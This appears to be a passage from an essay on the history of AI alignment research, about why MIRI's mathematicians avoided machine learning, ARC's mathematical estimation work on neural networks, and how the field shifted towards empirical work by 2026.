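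Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments by Galileo, Einstein and others had produced some of the most useful concepts in science. The critic agreed that such thinking was valuable but said those ideas succeeded because scientists later tested them. Researchers cannot yet test a theory of superintelligence on a superintelligence. They could test parts of it on weaker systems, but Altair expects to learn little from doing so, which is close to the real disagreement.

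His reasons are mostly strategic, and someone who enjoyed experiments could accept them. But he also wrote that he feels no pull towards more data. It is hard to know whether this is because data would not help, or whether feeling no pull makes that easy for him to believe. He spoke only for himself, though he suspected that other researchers in the field would agree.

Benson-Tilsen, by contrast, left alignment research. In the comments on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), he said that he had been away from it for a couple of years and now wanted people to work on increasing human intelligence. He guessed that three times all the alignment research of the previous two decades would still not come close to solving the problem. If skill had determined his choices, he might have been expected to stay in logic, where he had training. He chose a subject that had little to do with either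 logic or neural networks because he thought it more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar view, so his choice was not entirely independent of MIRI's.

Demski continued to work on the question behind the Löbian obstacle, for example in his 2025 paper *Understanding Trust*. He kept doing the same kind of work after his MIRI salary ended, so MIRI's instructions were not his reason for continuing.

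### What people said afterwards

Kosoy gave the most direct testimony for the skills explanation. In 2024, she wrote that MIRI had suffered from some degree of "echo-chamberism", excessive influence by its founders and, because of hubris, too little engagement with earlier research. She also said that it had been "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers", which seems to mean that it looked for problems to fit its methods instead of methods to fit the problems.

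She is a good witness because MIRI had supported her research and she still admired much about it. She had mostly kept quiet while MIRI was paying her. She said it had never pressured her, but that criticising the people who write your paycheck is still unnerving. Researchers who depended on MIRI may therefore have had more doubts in the 2010s than they published.

However, her remark is a short item in a list, without examples, and she did not mention machine learning. She considers the broad aims of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment, and she didn't conclude that MIRI should have given up mathematics. Her ideal is mathematical theory combined with experiments that test it and produce data for it. By this standard, MIRI's mistake was to do too few experiments and give too little attention to other people's mathematics.

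A harsher critic wrote in late 2021, after MIRI published a discussion in which Yudkowsky was pessimistic about nearly all alignment research. The critic accused some of the field's first thinkers of following "their own nerd-sniping", or letting an irresistible puzzle distract them. He thought MIRI's persistence while deep learning kept improving showed too much attachment to one way of seeing the problem. He noted that even Hubinger, then at MIRI, believed people could align AI built from current methods. The critic later apologised for his aggressive tone and for being uncharitable, but maintained that the underlying issues mattered.

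Several people answered him. One compared Yudkowsky to a man trying to cure ageing whose colleagues said they agreed with him and then proposed radiotherapy for cancer. Another imagined engineers developing ever stronger metals for a bridge to the moon. The metals do improve, but the bridge will fail however strong they are, because the moon moves relative to the Earth. On this view, MIRI's leaders understood the problem well enough to see that most work on neural networks would not solve it, and puzzles had nothing to do with their choice. A third commenter made the more practical suggestion that somebody who has concluded in theory that exercise cannot build his muscles could still go to the gym for a month and see.

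Yudkowsky said in that discussion that he had "a few stupid ideas" he could investigate in machine learning, so he had not ruled it out. But MIRI's one attempt at a machine learning agenda had been brief, theoretical and half-hearted. The commenter's small test would have been more informative than another argument about whether the field was hopeless.

Taylor also published recollections in 2021, but they were mainly about secrecy, pressure and mental health in and around MIRI, and less about why it chose its subject. Her 2017 statement is better evidence on that question because she wrote it within months of the work it describes.

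### Memories of what Yudkowsky believed

After the 2025 book came out, critics asked why Yudkowsky's conclusions had stayed the same when AI had developed so differently from what he expected. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk*, wrote that he had been sceptical of neural networks for years, though she gave him credit for admitting the mistake. A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy complained that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write a self-improving AI by hand, had mocked neural networks and had played down the importance of computing power.

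Another critic went further. He was quite sure he remembered Yudkowsky claiming, in about 2015 or 2016, that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to general intelligence. Someone else replied by quoting Yudkowsky's 2008 statement that systems of the usual symbolic kind would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". In January 2026, the critic reread the old Facebook comments, found that he had misremembered important details, and asked readers to treat his account as unreliable.

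A MIRI employee defended Yudkowsky in the same exchange. He said that Yudkowsky, for as long as he had followed him, had been fairly agnostic about how people would build general AI and had guessed at methods with "a sort of casual shrug". The employee argued that it was never crucial whether neural networks or symbolic AI would succeed, because a powerful enough system of either kind would be very hard to make safe. Deep learning made the problem worse, since its designers understand less of what they build.

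This is a fair account of the argument for danger, which does not depend on how AI is built. It fits Yudkowsky's own views less well, since he wrote in 1998 that thought had to be programmed by hand and believed in 2013 that neural networks had lost out to other approaches. It also doesn't show what MIRI should have studied, because Yudkowsky could be right that every route to superintelligence is dangerous and still have lost years by misjudging which route people would take.

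Speaking for himself, the employee also thought that agent foundations had been a "slam dunk" at the time, and that the failed engineering programme had been the right bet. The accounts from MIRI's side therefore include regret about results and predictions, but hardly any suggestion that its people's skills determined what they researched. People rarely notice such an influence on themselves, so their failure to mention it is weak evidence against it.

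### Mathematicians who study neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small Berkeley nonprofit that Christiano founded, has staff with backgrounds similar to those of MIRI's mathematicians, but they study trained networks. According to MATS, Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice president of research, has a doctorate in set theory, and Victor Lecomte worked on computational complexity. Mike Winer's background is in statistical physics.

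ARC also recruits much as MIRI did. In 2023, it wanted people with a strong theoretical background in mathematics, physics or computer science, whether or not they had worked on alignment. It described its research as often similar to pure mathematics or theoretical computer science. ARC requires mathematical maturity for the mentoring it offers through MATS, and lists basic experience of running experiments on small networks as optional.

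So mathematicians can study neural networks without becoming experimenters. ARC's main aim is to explain a network's behaviour from its structure, without having to run it on examples. A single unit shows the idea. Suppose its input *x* varies according to the standard bell curve, and it outputs *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. One way to find its average output is to try many random inputs. With 100 of them, the typical error is about 0.06, and reducing it to 0.001 takes roughly 340,000. But calculus gives the answer directly:

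average output = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

A whole network is much harder, because each layer changes the distribution of values that the next one receives. In a wide network with random parameters, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its input stays close to a bell curve and a similar calculation can be repeated at each layer. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC reported that its estimates for these networks were more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. (An MLP is a simple type of neural network.) ARC regards this as part of the first step in a longer argument, because the networks have not yet been trained to do anything interesting.

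Eric Neyman, who first worked at ARC as an intern in 2022, credited most of its recent progress to reorganising its work around a more specific goal, outperforming random sampling. He wrote in *ARC progress update* (2025) that this goal was more concrete than ARC's earlier ones and closer to useful applications. MIRI's machine learning agenda had lacked a clear standard of success. Although ARC's work is also mathematical, its researchers can find errors in their estimates by comparing them with the result of running the network.

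Christiano agrees with MIRI that the opacity of neural networks is a problem. He thinks it is at the root of the alignment problem, because people who don't know why a network works can't tell what would make it stop working. MIRI concluded in 2018 that it should look for another way to build AI, whereas Christiano concluded that somebody should explain the networks. His plan assumes that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he considers very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, to which he gives less than even odds. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, and he hopes that gradient descent, which discovers the patterns in a network, can also be made to search for their explanations.

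He reasons about strategy much as MIRI did. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and wants some people to prepare for that case. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Allowing for smaller benefits too, he estimates that its work could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC may well find out within six to twelve months.

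MIRI's premises and a mathematician's skills therefore do not necessarily lead away from machine learning. ARC differs from MIRI mainly in its judgement of how difficult it is to understand a trained network. Yudkowsky and Amodei had identified this question in October 2013, and a mathematician could have worked on it then, though with fewer methods to start from. ARC's example is strong evidence against the idea that mathematical training kept MIRI away from neural networks. It is much weaker evidence against attributing MIRI's avoidance to a taste for theory, which both organisations share.

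### How the whole field changed

By 2026, most people in alignment worked on machine learning. Christiano sorted the large majority of current research into three categories: shaping how models behave in situations unlike their training, preventing malicious behaviour, and detecting misalignment. He thought the largest exception was ambitious research on the internal workings of networks. A commenter argued instead that most work described as alignment was reinforcement learning in which developers rewarded models for things vaguely associated with good behaviour. Neither mentioned agent foundations as a substantial part of the field.

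Evidence from training programmes suggests the same. Of the research streams that MATS listed for winter 2026, eight had the label "empirical" and two had the label "theory", with one stream included in both counts. Others covered subjects such as security, biosecurity and governance. Streams differ in size, so these counts don't show how many people worked in each area, and the labels don't show what participants had studied before.

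A field's focus can change because new people join, even if no one already in it changes their mind. For example, using invented numbers, a field might start with 100 researchers, 50 of whom work on agent foundations. If 900 people join and 5% of them choose agent foundations, the share working on it falls from 50% to 9.5%. A smaller share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers considered MIRI's approach and rejected it.

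| | Agent foundations | Everyone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| After growth, if nobody changes subject | 50 + 45 = 95 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| After growth, if 20 of the original 50 also leave for machine learning | 30 + 45 = 75 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

Newcomers alone reduce the share of theorists from 50% to 9.5%. If two-fifths of the original theorists also change their minds, it falls by only another two percentage points. A large shift among the people who knew the arguments best therefore barely changes the total. Measuring persuasion requires following the same people over time, as the table of careers does for a few of them. In that table, engineers and learning theorists moved towards neural networks, while most of the agent foundations researchers did not.

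Newcomers are not independent judges either. Kosoy wrote that when MIRI essentially declared defeat, many people took it to mean that any approach of that kind was doomed. If she is right, some newcomers avoided agent foundations because they trusted MIRI's later pessimism, without examining the mathematics themselves. Others had practical reasons. Someone entering the field in 2025 could run experiments on capable language models and look for a job at a company that built them, which nobody could have done in 2013.

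In 2026, mathematicians began moving towards AI on their own initiative. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, by an academic mathematician, reported that amateurs were using AI to prove important theorems, that the writer's colleagues feared for their jobs, and that some of the best mathematicians were joining OpenAI without having thought for five minutes about whether AI might cause human extinction. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, had gone to OpenAI to work on safety. Mathematical training evidently did not stop people from working at a machine learning company once they had a strong enough reason to go.

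The discussion turned to what they could do for alignment instead. One participant recalled that in about 2012 to 2014 MIRI said alignment might look like a programming problem but was "more of a math problem", and tried to divide it into pieces mathematicians would enjoy. He asked whether this had produced any useful work or attracted anyone the general arguments would not have persuaded. Another participant replied that many of the old problems were either too vague or too hard. Proofs about arbitrary programs are difficult because programs vary so much, and making a vague problem precise may remove its connection with AI. A working mathematician who sometimes thought about these problems had the same impression. Others recommended Kosoy's research or a job at ARC. One mathematician had just opened a public collection of more than 100 pages of open problems, most of them written with help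 from AI systems.
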